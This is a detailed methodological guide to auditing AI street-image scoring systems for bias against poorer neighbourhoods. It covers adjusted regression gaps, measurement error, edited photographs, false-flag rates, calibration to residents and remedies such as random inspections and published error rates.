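The audit should use the same model version, prompt, scale and image size as the real system. If the real prompt includes the neighbourhood's name, the audit's prompt should too, and a second run without the name can show how much the name affects the ratings. The company hosting the model can also affect them. Nguyen and Lin used a single host for DeepSeek V4 because switching between hosts, some of which ran differently compressed versions, gave inconsistent ratings for identical prompts.

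A prompt can also invite stereotypes. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on edited portraits. When the models had to choose between two versions of a person, the prompt asked them to approximate how society might judge people by appearance, even if that judgement was a stereotype. The researchers report similar results with other wordings. Still, an audit of a city's system should use the city's own question, because a model may answer it differently.

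Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Nguyen and Lin repeated their test with ten prompts that varied the phrasing, scale, framing and persona. Their main results held for most models, but the smallest model gave every neighbourhood the same rating under four of the prompts. Identical ratings produce a gap of zero, but they don't show that the model is fair.

The auditor should ask the model each question several times and average the answers. If the model compares two photographs, the auditor should present them in both orders. In the portrait study, the researchers kept a comparison only if the model chose the same image both times. They discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer. Refusals were most common for the question about perceived safety.

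Refusals can hide a gap if they are more common for poor streets. Suppose a model would give eight poor streets a score of 5 and two others a 2, while rich streets average 6.5. The poor streets average 4.4, so the gap is −2.1. If the model refuses to score the two streets it would have scored 2, the average rises to 5 and the gap shrinks to −1.5, even though the model is now less useful in the poor area. The auditor should therefore report refusals and vague answers separately for each income band.

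### Calculate the adjusted gap

With the scores collected, a regression estimates how much of the raw gap remains between streets with similar conditions and risk in the same city:

score = a + b × poor + c × conditions + d × risk + city + error

- **Score** is the model's average answer for one image.
- **a** is the expected score for a street in a richer area of a chosen reference city, with average conditions and risk.
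- **Poor** is 1 for a poorer area and 0 for a richer one, so **b** is the adjusted gap.
- **Conditions** measures litter, damage and other visible problems in standard deviations from the average, with higher values for worse streets. **c** is the change in score for each standard deviation.
- **Risk** is a measured danger, such as the homicide rate, on the same kind of scale. **d** is its effect on the score.
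- **City** is an amount added to or subtracted from every score in a city, so that the regression compares streets within cities.
- **Error** is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

The auditor can add terms for image date, season and quality. Nguyen and Lin used the logarithm of income instead of two income groups, which avoids an arbitrary cutoff between rich and poor. This version of the equation assumes that the gap is the same size in every city, so it is worth running the regression separately for each city.

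Human raters should record street conditions using a checklist, without seeing the model's scores. Counting rubbish bags and broken windows is safer than asking for an overall impression, because Chicago residents perceived more disorder in poorer neighbourhoods even when trained observers recorded the same amount. If the raters have the same tendency, part of the model's penalty on poverty will show up in the regression as a justified response to litter.

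In a hypothetical audit, poorer areas score 1.8 points lower than richer ones. Conditions in the poorer areas are 1.2 standard deviations worse, and the regression estimates that each standard deviation of worse conditions lowers the score by 1.0 point. Measured risk is the same in both groups.

Part explained by conditions = 1.2 × −1.0 = −1.2

Adjusted gap = −1.8 − (−1.2) = −0.6

The model seems to take 0.6 points off a street for being in a poor area.

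### Check whether noise created the gap

The −0.6 could also result from poor measurement. Checkers may miss rubbish behind a parked van or mistake a shadow for a crack. Random mistakes like these weaken the apparent link between conditions and scores. Suppose each standard deviation really lowers the score by 1.5 points, but noise has shrunk the estimate to 1.0. With the true effect, the calculation becomes:

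Part explained by conditions = 1.2 × −1.5 = −1.8

Adjusted gap = −1.8 − (−1.8) = 0

The model does not penalize poverty. The regression found a penalty because, among streets with the same recorded conditions, those in poorer areas were actually in worse condition on average. This happens because a clean rating is more likely to be wrong in an area where many streets are dirty.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days, to illustrate the problem. In the paper's simulated data, the link between the two disappeared after controlling for the recorded temperature. When the simulations controlled for people's imprecise ratings of the heat instead, a false link remained in 92% of 10,000 runs.

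A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because it only makes the estimate more precise around the wrong value. In one scenario with 30,000 observations, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that the chance of a false finding was 76% with unreliable measures and 25% with fairly reliable ones, when the intended rate was 5%. Audits of street-view images can easily be that large.

Noise can also hide a real effect. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* (2006) explains that if two factors tend to occur together and push the result in the same direction, measuring one badly exaggerates the effect of the other. This is usually the case on streets, since poor areas tend to have worse upkeep and a biased model would lower its ratings for both poverty and poor upkeep.

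In the invented audit, the estimate would shrink from 1.5 to 1.0 if random error made up a third of the variation in one checker's ratings among streets in the same income group. Averaging several checkers' ratings reduces that error, provided they make their mistakes independently.

| Checkers per image | Share of variation that is real | Estimated effect | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | −1.00 | −0.60 |
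| 2 | 80% | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 6 | 92% | −1.38 | −0.14 |
| Perfect measure | 100% | −1.50 | 0 |

Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that a moderately reliable measure could produce more false findings than a very unreliable one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) re-examined the mathematics and concluded that the corresponding pattern in the size of the bias was an artefact. An auditor therefore needn't worry that a second checker will make the adjustment worse.

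If extra checkers are too expensive for the whole sample, two people can rate a small part of it. The auditor can use their agreement to estimate the noise in the ratings, then include that estimate in a statistical model designed for measurement error. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend this kind of model over ordinary regression.

*Dangers of residual confounding* (2021) suggests a further check, which is to swap the predictor and the outcome. The auditor would compare the condition of poorer and richer streets that have the same score. If the model penalises poverty, the poorer streets should be in better condition, because they had to be tidier to get that score. If they are in worse condition, the two analyses conflict and noise may have created the original gap. The check isn't conclusive, because random variation in the model's scores can distort the second comparison too.

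### Decide what the adjustment should leave out

An audit can also adjust for too much. A street may have broken pavements because the council has ignored it for decades, or peeling paint because its residents can't afford a decorator. If the audit adjusts for these conditions, a gap of zero means only that the model treats equally neglected streets alike. If a city then used the scores to give renovation grants to well-kept streets, neglected streets would miss out again, and the adjusted gap would not reveal it.

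An adjustment can hide the very unfairness in dispute. Redlining, the example Jung and colleagues used, is an extreme case. An audit should therefore report more than one gap.

| Question | Gap to report |
|---|---|
| Will poorer areas get lower scores and bear more of the consequences? | Raw gap |
| Does the model mark down poorer streets that are equally well kept? | Gap adjusted for visible conditions |
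| Does the model exaggerate the danger in poorer areas? | Gap adjusted for measured risk |
| Does a grant programme disadvantage areas that the city has neglected? | Raw gap in grants, or the gap adjusted only for need |

Auditors can use the gap adjusted for both conditions and risk to detect a model's reaction to class cues, but not every kind of unfairness. A safety model could score two equally littered streets the same and still exaggerate the danger in poor areas by treating litter as a sign of violence.

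Where the decision has a measurable goal, Jung and colleagues offer a way to avoid choosing the factors one by one. Applied to a blight score, their method has three steps:

1. Use all the available information, including income, to estimate the chance that an inspector would find a violation at each home.
2. Compare how often the software flags homes in richer and poorer areas that have the same estimated chance.
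3. Calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain any remaining gap.

The first step requires inspecting randomly chosen homes, because inspecting only flagged homes would carry the software's errors into the estimate. The third step also works for the simpler regression. In the invented audit, poor lighting could explain the gap of −0.6 if, after adjustment for conditions, lighting were 0.6 standard deviations worse in the poorer areas and each standard deviation of worse lighting lowered the score by 1 point. The auditor can then check whether a lighting difference that large is plausible.

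### Compare matched pairs of streets

Matching is easier to explain than regression. The auditor pairs a street in a poorer area with a street in a richer area of the same city, choosing streets with the same amount of litter and damage. The streets should also have similar road types and crime rates, and the photographs should come from similar dates and seasons. The average difference in score within the pairs is an estimate of the adjusted gap.

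Nguyen and Lin's procedure for matching neighbourhoods could serve as a template. They set fixed limits for a high and a low share of Black or Hispanic residents and left out the neighbourhoods in between. They then used a matching algorithm to choose the set of pairs with the smallest total difference in crime rates, and rejected any pair whose rates differed by more than half a standard deviation. A street audit would replace ethnicity with income and match on visible conditions as well as crime.

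Matching also shows when the data are too limited for a fair comparison. Chicago provided only eight usable pairs because segregation left few comparable neighbourhoods. A regression will still produce an estimate for such a city, but only by extrapolating to combinations of crime and ethnicity that barely exist there.

Matched pairs of real streets always differ in something the auditor hasn't measured, such as the width of the road or the view behind the houses. Matching also doesn't remove measurement error, so a poor street that appears as clean as its richer partner may have more litter that the checker missed.

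### Change one class cue in the photograph

Editing a photograph can solve the problem of unmeasured differences. For the swept terrace described earlier, an image editor could replace the old cars with new ones and leave everything else unchanged. If the safety score rose, the cars would be the reason. Other versions could change only the window frames or the shop sign.

A good test would also include littered versions of the same street. The invented scores below show what a model with a class penalty might return.

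| | Old cars | New cars |
|---|---|---|
| Swept pavement | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Littered pavement | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Litter lowers this street's score by 1.8 points regardless of which cars are parked there, and old cars lower it by 0.8 points with or without litter. The score therefore depends on both disorder and class.

No published study appears to have run this test on street scenes by changing only a class cue. The closest experiments changed upkeep, greenery or road markings. In *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, Tang and Law (2026) made single edits to photographs of 50 places in Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore. The edited images were scored for safety from 0 to 10 by a specialised network trained on Place Pulse 2.0, not by a multimodal model or by people.

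| Edit | Valid images | Average change in safety score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint a pedestrian crossing | 15 | +0.77 | 0.26 to 1.26 |
| Add some greenery | 32 | +0.65 | 0.24 to 1.07 |
| Repair a façade | 4 | +0.52 | 0.11 to 0.95 |
| Clean a surface | 38 | +0.35 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Remove litter | 25 | +0.30 | −0.13 to 0.74 |
| Reduce the number of signs | 5 | −0.63 | −1.29 to −0.15 |

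The edits raised scores by an average of about 0.7 in San Francisco and Santiago but had no clear effect in Abuja or Singapore. With ten places per city and different edits in each, this may not reflect a real difference between the cities. Such a difference is still worth checking for in an audit, because residents of some cities may be unable to raise their street's score by cleaning it up.

*GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 12 computer-generated street scenes. Repairing the façades raised the safety score by 0.96 points out of 10 and the wealth score by 0.94. A repaired façade looks both better kept and more expensive, so this result can't show which made the street seem safer. A broader edit to the built environment raised the wealth score by a similar amount, 0.98, but raised the safety score by only 0.34,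 which was not statistically significant. Looking richer may therefore not be enough to make a street seem safer to GPT-4o, though 12 scenes are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Make sure the edit changed nothing else

Image editors often change more than the user asked for. In Tang and Law's experiment, 177 of 250 proposed edits passed a check by GPT-5.4. Of the 73 failures, 45 showed no visible change to the target and 25 changed something elsewhere in the picture.

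Studies from the past two years offer several safeguards:

- **Restore the background.** *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) combined the edited area from one image with the surroundings from the other, so that each pair was identical outside that area.
- **Measure the change.** In the portrait study, Chen, Huang and colleagues compared pixels before and after editing. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it.
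- **Include a placebo.** Zhang and colleagues also ran each scene through the editor with an instruction to make no intentional visible change. They subtracted the placebo's score from the edited scene's score, which removed any effect of the editing process itself.
- **Hide the purpose.** GPT-4o scored their images one at a time, without being told which edit each contained.

Generating a whole street from scratch is riskier. In *Designing streetscapes from street-view imagery using diffusion models*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on images of Chicago and Orlando. They could specify the shares of trees, sky, buildings and road in words and fix the road's position with an outline. When they raised the requested share of trees from about 9% to 23% of the picture and lowered that of sky, the actual share of trees rose from about 5% to 15%. An auditor should therefore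 measure what the generator produced rather than rely on the request.

The outline controlled the road more reliably than the written request did. With the same outline, the road barely changed even when the requested share of the picture rose from about 6% to 36%. A test for class bias could use a similar outline to keep the litter, cracks and damaged walls in place while the generator changed the cars. That would need a generator trained to follow outlines of those features, since this one handled only road outlines.

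Even a technically perfect edit meant to change only how wealthy a street looks may also change how well maintained it looks. New window frames, for example, look both more expensive and better maintained. People who don't know the purpose of the test should rate the upkeep shown in both versions of each image, and the auditor should drop any pair that they rate differently.

An expensive car may also look out of place beside a cheap house. The portrait study had a similar problem when the editor put a woman's face on a man's body or the reverse. The models estimated salaries 11.2% higher for men than for women when the edited face matched the gender in the original photograph, and 14.8% higher when it didn't, so the mismatch may have widened a gap that already existed. A street audit can guard against this effect by editing in both directions, putting new cars on poor streets and old cars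 on rich ones.

The portrait results are also a reason to test every question the real system asks. When only the face changed, models favoured men when judging income but women when judging who seemed safer to approach. A model that passes a test for class bias on wealth or upkeep could still fail one on safety.

### Count the false flags

For a system that flags properties, errors matter more than average scores. The auditor should draw a random sample of all scanned homes, flagged or not, and send inspectors who don't know which ones the software flagged. The auditor should then compare, across income bands, the share of homes without a violation that the software flags and the share of violations that it misses. If the software wrongly flagged 4% of homes without violations in richer areas and 12% in poorer ones, a sample of about 180 such homes from each group would give an 80% chance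 of detecting the difference.

The share of flags that are correct is easier to measure, because inspectors need to visit only the flagged homes, but it can be misleading. In this invented example, the software finds 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of homes without violations in both areas.

| | Richer area | Poorer area |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Homes with a violation | 100 | 300 |
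| Violations flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Other homes wrongly flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 87% |

The software's error rates are identical in both areas, but it seems stricter towards the richer one, where more than a third of its flags are wrong because there are fewer violations. Jung and colleagues give a similar warning about bank loans. If a bank accepts every applicant with at least a 90% chance of repaying, one group of borrowers may repay 95% of the time and another 99%, even though both faced the same rule.

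### Ask the residents

Residents can identify errors that neither a checklist nor crime figures would reveal. The auditor should recruit residents from both richer and poorer areas and give them the same photographs, question and scale as the model. National ratings can't replace residents' ratings, because in the Detroit survey GPT-4o's disorder scores matched the national ratings far better than they matched the residents'.

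Auditors can measure this bias by subtracting the residents' score from the model's score for each street and averaging the differences within each income band. If the model scores rich streets 0.2 points lower than residents do and poor streets 1.5 points lower, it penalizes poor streets by an extra 1.3 points relative to the residents' scores. A correlation between the two sets of scores wouldn't reveal this penalty.

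People may judge their own street by what they know about it rather than by what the photograph shows. Asking each person to rate both familiar and unfamiliar streets helps separate local knowledge from differences in taste. Letting people comment after each rating can also reveal what the model missed, such as a path that floods.

### Work out how certain the gap is

Photographs from one neighbourhood tend to resemble each other, so 50 of them contain less information than 50 from different places. A standard formula gives the number of independent images to which a sample is equivalent:

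effective number = total images / [1 + (images per neighbourhood − 1) × r]

When the correlation r between scores for images from the same neighbourhood is 0.2, two samples of 2,000 images have very different values.

| Neighbourhoods | Images in each | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 185 |
| 400 | 5 | 1,111 |

A few images from each of many neighbourhoods are therefore better than many images from each of a few. Asking the model about the same photograph 30 times makes that photograph's score more reliable but doesn't add any streets to the sample.

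The auditor can estimate the uncertainty in the gap with a bootstrap. A computer draws neighbourhoods at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original. It keeps all the images from each one, recalculates the gap and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for the gap. Nguyen and Lin resampled neighbourhoods 2,000 times. For edited images, the computer should draw original photographs along with all their edited versions, as Chen, Huang and colleagues did for their portraits.

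Ignoring the similarity within neighbourhoods can make an uncertain result look firm. Suppose a calculation that ignores it gives an adjusted gap of −0.6 on the 40-neighbourhood sample, with a margin of error of 0.2. Accounting for the similarity makes the margin about 3.3 times as wide, so the range runs from −1.26 to +0.06. The audit then hasn't established a penalty on poor streets, but it hasn't ruled one out either, because a penalty of more than a point is still consistent with the data.

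## What reduces the bias and what does not

If an audit finds that a model penalizes poor streets, the city can change the question it asks the model, adjust the scores, retrain the model, or change how staff use the results. Asking the model about visible facts has the best support, although the studies behind this approach measured how well the model's answers agreed with people's and did not measure the penalty on poor streets.

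### Ask about visible facts

A model asked "Is this a bad area?" can base its answer on everything it associates with the houses, the cars and the place. "Is there rubbish on the pavement?" is a narrower question, and anyone can check the answer against the photograph.

In the 2025 Montreal benchmark by Mushkani, twelve people from seven community organisations and the models filled in the same form, with 30 items ranging from vegetation and seating to overall impression. Most models matched people better on visible properties than on impressions, but Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no difference, and Qwen2.5-VL did slightly worse on visible properties.

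On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged 0.39 to 0.47 on the easiest items, which included vegetation, layout and the number of people. They scored close to zero on sustainability and cultural elements. The best model, Claude Sonnet, averaged 0.31 across the whole form. Models tended to do better on items where people agreed with each other, so factual questions may be easier partly because they have clearer answers.

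Models can still miss a visible problem. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* tested three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash, on 300 photographs of Beijing roads. The models found between 4.8% and 23.7% of the damage. Suppose 60% of roads in a poorer area and 20% in a richer one are damaged, and a model finds a fifth of the damaged roads in each. It would report damage on 12% and 4% of roads, which would shrink the gap from 40 points to 8, and the poorer area would lose repairs it needs.

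When the same study added false records to the prompts, GPT-4o-mini repeated the one about road damage for almost every photograph, and Qwen3.5 Flash did so for 42%. A city should therefore keep complaint histories and past violations out of the prompt, because the model may report them as new observations.

### Add an expert's criteria

More detailed instructions can reduce guesswork. In *Can a Large Language Model Assess Urban Design Quality?*, Cai, Kuriyama and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 rate 42 street views of Singapore for pedestrian safety and attractiveness. They used one prompt with no criteria and three that listed 21 criteria for each quality, in increasing detail.

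The model gave significantly higher scores when the prompt included no criteria. One street had the lowest average safety score under that prompt but a middling one under the others. Adding detail to the criteria hardly changed the total scores, but it made the answers to many individual items more consistent. With only vague criteria, the model counted a pedestrian crossing as street furniture and inferred speed bumps or similar devices from a narrow road and its markings. With full definitions, it gave a low score for traffic calming because no such devices were visible.

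Nobody rated the photographs for comparison, so it is unclear whether the lower scores were more accurate. Some criteria, such as the perceived crime rate and security at night, also could not be checked in a photograph. A model can only guess at these, and it may guess from class cues.

*StreetLens* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving a model the materials researchers use to train human observers. A researcher uploads related papers, examples that people have already coded, and a codebook that lists the questions and permitted answers. A language model uses the papers to describe the expert whose role the image model should play, then rewrites each codebook question as a clear instruction. The image model, InternVL3-2B, answers from the photographs and explains its answers.

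Kim and colleagues report no accuracy results. They plan to measure how closely the system agrees with trained observers, as researchers do when they check a new human coder. If the observers' examples marked cheap houses as decayed, the model would learn to do the same, so even close agreement would leave the bias in place.

### How a checklist can still encode class

A checklist can penalise poor streets even if every answer is correct. For example, a hypothetical checklist gives one point each for a clean pavement, unbroken windows, no graffiti, street trees and a recently renovated façade. A tidy terrace on a poor street gets three points, while an equally tidy, leafy avenue gets five. The two-point gap comes entirely from the trees and the renovation, which cost money.

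The wording of an item can also contain a judgment. In their most detailed prompt, Cai and colleagues told the model to give the lowest score for graffiti on buildings, "indicating a sense of unsafety". The model could accurately detect a mural and still have to treat it as a sign of danger.

Allowing only one answer can make equally maintained streets look different in the results. The maintenance item in the Montreal benchmark required a single choice from "clean", "dirty", "well maintained", "neglected" and "recently renovated", but a swept street with peeling paint could be both clean and neglected. A model could label such streets "neglected" in poor areas and "clean" in rich ones.

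Whoever writes the checklist should justify each item by what the score will be used for. For example, a score used to send out cleaners should count rubbish, and one used to plan lighting should count broken street lights. Reporting each item separately is also safer than giving a single total, because residents can see whether a low result came from litter or from old paint.

### Calibrate to residents' ratings

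A checklist doesn't determine how much each item should count. Calibration sets those weights by comparing the model's answers with human ratings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UrbanAlign*, using GPT-4o and pairs of Place Pulse photographs:

1. GPT-4o scored both photographs from 1 to 10 on several features, such as lighting and building maintenance.
2. The system found pairs with similar differences that people had already compared, typically 20 of them.
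3. A regression estimated how much each feature had mattered in those comparisons.
4. The system used these weights to predict which of the two new photographs people would choose.

| Method | Average agreement with the crowd on six questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o chooses a photograph directly | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o scores features, without calibration | 55.9% |
| Feature scores with one set of weights for each question | 61.2% |
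| Feature scores with weights from similar pairs | 72.2% |

Calibration improved agreement, raising it from 68.4% to 81.6% for judgments of safety. Breaking the question into features didn't improve agreement by itself. The test sets were small, so the margins of error were 5 to 10 percentage points.

The extra accuracy is in matching the crowd's opinions, and the crowd may rate streets lower for looking poor. UrbanAlign derived its "local" weights from similar-looking photographs, not from people who lived nearby.

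Calibrating a model to residents' judgments requires recruiting residents as raters. Muller and colleagues used only London photographs, but 148 of their 207 raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Londoners' answers differed significantly from other raters' on 3 of the 14 image pairs used to compare the two groups. The project collected 25,987 comparisons for 25,154 images, just over one per image, and the predictions of a model trained on them correlated with the ratings at only 0.16.

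Collecting many ratings of a few images is better than spreading the same number of ratings over many images. Parkinson and colleagues estimated that even a perfect model's correlation with the average ratings of their Huddersfield images could be at most 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. Twenty ratings for each of 200 images would take 4,000 ratings, slightly more than they collected in total.

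One study recommends recalibrating its system to local ratings from Huddersfield but has not tested this. Its results show that improving a model on other data is no substitute. A version that scored 44% better on a benchmark of 49 photographs from another country agreed with the Huddersfield raters no better than the original.

### When residents share the stigma

Residents can correct a model's ignorance of their area, but they may share its prejudices. Suppose the swept terrace deserves a 6 for upkeep and a model gives it a 4. Calibrating the model to residents' ratings halves the error if they give the terrace a 5, but increases it if they give it a 3.

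The second case is plausible. Sampson and Raudenbush found that Chicago residents perceived more disorder in poorer and minority neighbourhoods than in others where trained observers recorded the same amount. High agreement with residents can't rule out a shared bias. *Interpretable Multimodal Framework for Human-Centered Street Assessment* (2025) reports 89.3% consistency between a model's ratings and residents' combined ratings, but the two could have matched just as well if both had penalised poor streets.

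Calibration should use the same standard as the audit. Scores for fear should be calibrated against residents' ratings, and scores for litter or damage against trained observers' counts. Both the residents and the observers should come from poorer and richer areas in known proportions. Otherwise, calibration may fit the model to the opinions that people in rich districts hold about poor ones.

### Retrain on more varied images

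Retraining could help if a model misjudges some streets because its training data included few like them. Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Geographic Bias in Urban Streetscape Inference via Lifelong Learning*, trained a specialised image-scoring system on 12 cities, one after another. The training gave extra weight to the city where predictions were worst and kept 2,000 earlier images to help the system retain what it had learned.

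With the extra weight, the reported gap in accuracy between cities fell from 0.176 to 0.094, and overall accuracy rose slightly. The system also did better than older methods on Lagos, Mexico City and São Paulo when the training left those cities out. However, the paper defines the gap as the standard deviation of accuracy across cities and elsewhere gives 0.012 for what seems to be the same quantity, so it is unclear how much the gap shrank.

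The result also concerns differences between cities. Zhang acknowledges that differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods within a city need separate audits.

*Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) examines ways to improve how models handle images from lower-income homes, but its photographs show household items such as stoves and toothbrushes. No published study appears to have retrained a multimodal model on street scenes and measured whether its penalty on poor-looking streets shrank.

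### Remove income from the embeddings

Another idea is to leave the photographs alone and edit the numbers that represent them. *SANER* (2024) divides earlier methods of removing social bias from CLIP into two main types. In adversarial methods, a second network tries to guess a characteristic such as gender from the embedding, and training changes the embedding until the guesses fail. Projection methods find a direction in the embedding space that corresponds to the characteristic and subtract it:

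new embedding = e − (e · u)u

Here e is the original embedding, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and e · u measures how far e extends along u. For income, a researcher could estimate u by subtracting the average embedding of rich streets from that of poor streets, or the reverse.

Rich and poor streets also differ in upkeep, which makes it hard to isolate the income direction. For example, an embedding might have only two numbers, one for how expensive the buildings look and one for how clean the street is. If expensive streets in the sample also tend to be cleaner, the estimated income direction could be (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0).

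| Street | Before: expensive, clean | After: expensive, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Leafy avenue | 1, 1 | −0.12, 0.16 |
| Swept terrace | −1, 1 | −0.84, 1.12 |
| Littered lane | −1, −1 | 0.12, −0.16 |

A cleaning department needs to know about the difference in cleanliness between the avenue and the lane, but the edit removes most of it, and the swept terrace still looks cheap. Estimating the direction from pairs of photographs that differ only in class cues, like the edited pairs in an audit, should work better.

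*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) edits image and text embeddings together to keep pictures matched with the right words. In its tests on age, an earlier method, Biased-prompts, lowered some measures of bias but raised others. These experiments covered gender and age. No published study appears to have removed an income direction from embeddings of street scenes and tested the result.

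Even a successful edit to the encoder might not remove the bias from a model that writes answers, because its language model could still associate old cars or a neighbourhood's name with danger.

### Why personas and hidden names have disappointed

In the tests described earlier, persona prompts mainly raised or lowered models' caution about every place, but the models still ranked cities in nearly the same order.

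Hiding a neighbourhood's name removed a source of stereotypes but also accurate information about crime, and GPT-4o still rated Hispanic neighbourhoods lower when it had only coordinates. Names also affect ratings of photographs: when *UrbanFeel* (2025) attached false city names to 100 street views, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL generally rated them less positively than they did without a name. GPT-4o rated scenes as much less wealthy when the prompt placed them in Paris or Milan, perhaps because it applied a higher standard to those cities. Leaving out the name removes that influence, but the picture still contains class cues.

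### Less biased or only vaguer

A fix can shrink the gap between rich and poor streets by making every answer less informative. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much old cars and litter change a street's safety score under three versions of a model.

| Version | Effect of old cars | Effect of litter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Less biased | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Vaguer | −0.2 | −0.45 |

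Cars now have almost no effect on the less biased version's scores, and it still detects litter. The vaguer version's scores have all moved closer to the average, which divides the effects of both cars and litter by four. The order of the streets hasn't changed, so a city that inspects the lowest-scoring tenth will send inspectors to the same places as it would with the original version.

Refusals can be similarly misleading. When asked for an overall impression, several models in the Montreal benchmark answered "Not applicable" more often than people did. This may be partly because models were instructed to use that answer when uncertain, while people could also choose "Cannot judge". Mushkani warns that counting "Not applicable" as an ordinary answer can inflate agreement.

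Suppose people decline to judge four of ten streets. A model declines the same four and two others, and matches people on one of the remaining four. Counting shared refusals as matches gives 50% agreement, but on the six streets people judged, the model matched them only once (17%). A test of any remedy should therefore leave shared refusals out of the agreement score and check that the model still detects litter, damage or whatever else it is meant to assess.

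### Inspect some places at random

Since none of these remedies is certain to work, the city also needs ways to catch the errors that remain. Checking flagged homes can't reveal the violations the software missed. In this invented example, the software misses more violations in the richer district because it treats expensive houses as well-kept.

| | Richer district | Poorer district |
|---|---|---|
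| Homes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Homes with a violation | 100 | 100 |
| Homes flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 40 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Violations missed | 60 | 20 |

If staff visit every flagged home, they will find that 80% of the flags are correct in both districts. They could easily but mistakenly conclude that the software treats the districts equally and that the poorer one has twice as many violations.

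Suppose inspectors also visit 300 randomly chosen unflagged homes in each district. They should find about 19 violations in the richer district and 7 in the poorer one. The richer district has 950 unflagged homes, so the city can estimate that the software missed about 60 violations there (19/300 × 950). The same calculation for the poorer district's 900 unflagged homes gives 21. Adding the violations the software correctly flagged brings the total to about 100 in each district, so the software caught 80% of violations in the poorer district and only 40% in the richer one.

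Random inspections are expensive. The 600 random visits would find about 26 violations, while 150 visits to flagged homes would find 120. The city could spread the random visits over a year and combine the results, though chance would still make the estimates imprecise. It could also promise not to fine anyone because of a random visit, since the visits are meant to test the software. If the supplier retrains its model, it could use these cases as examples of violations that the old version missed.

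### Publish the errors and help before fining

The city should publish, for each income band, how many homes the software scanned and flagged, how many flags were wrong, how many violations it missed, and how many notices and fines followed. A map of low-scoring neighbourhoods would be less useful and could harm the people who live there. Parkinson and colleagues report scores for street segments and avoid ranking neighbourhoods, because rankings can reinforce bad reputations that places already have.

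Offering help before a fine doesn't make a score more accurate, but it reduces the harm when a flag is wrong or the owner can't afford to fix the problem. A city could collect dumped rubbish, give owners more time or pay for repairs. Dallas sends a letter first, but that doesn't help an owner who can't afford repairs. If Dallas contributed $3,000 to repairs in each of the roughly 300 enforcement cases it had by late September 2026, it would spend about $900,000, or about a third of the price of its three-year camera contract.

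Owners also need a practical way to contest a flag. The notice should include the photograph, its date, the rule in question and the feature the software detected. Someone who hasn't seen the severity score should review the case, and the city should hold any fine until the review is over. If the owner wins, the city should correct its records too, so the mistake doesn't influence later inspections or training.

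A written explanation makes an error easier to spot. The system built by Parkinson and colleagues stores the caption behind each score, so a resident can compare it with the photograph. But a readable caption can still lead to a bad score, because part of the scoring method ignores word order and handles negation badly. For example, "vegetation blocks visibility" and "vegetation does not block visibility" can produce similar results.

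Appeals can't replace random inspections, because people appeal only against flags they know about, and those with little time or money may not appeal at all. An individual appeal also leaves the rule in place. Mushkani proposes letting affected communities challenge the categories and scoring rules, and giving each change a version number and a public record. If residents persuaded a city to remove discoloured chimney paint from its list of violations, the city could run the old and new versions on the same photographs and publish how many flags disappeared in each income band.
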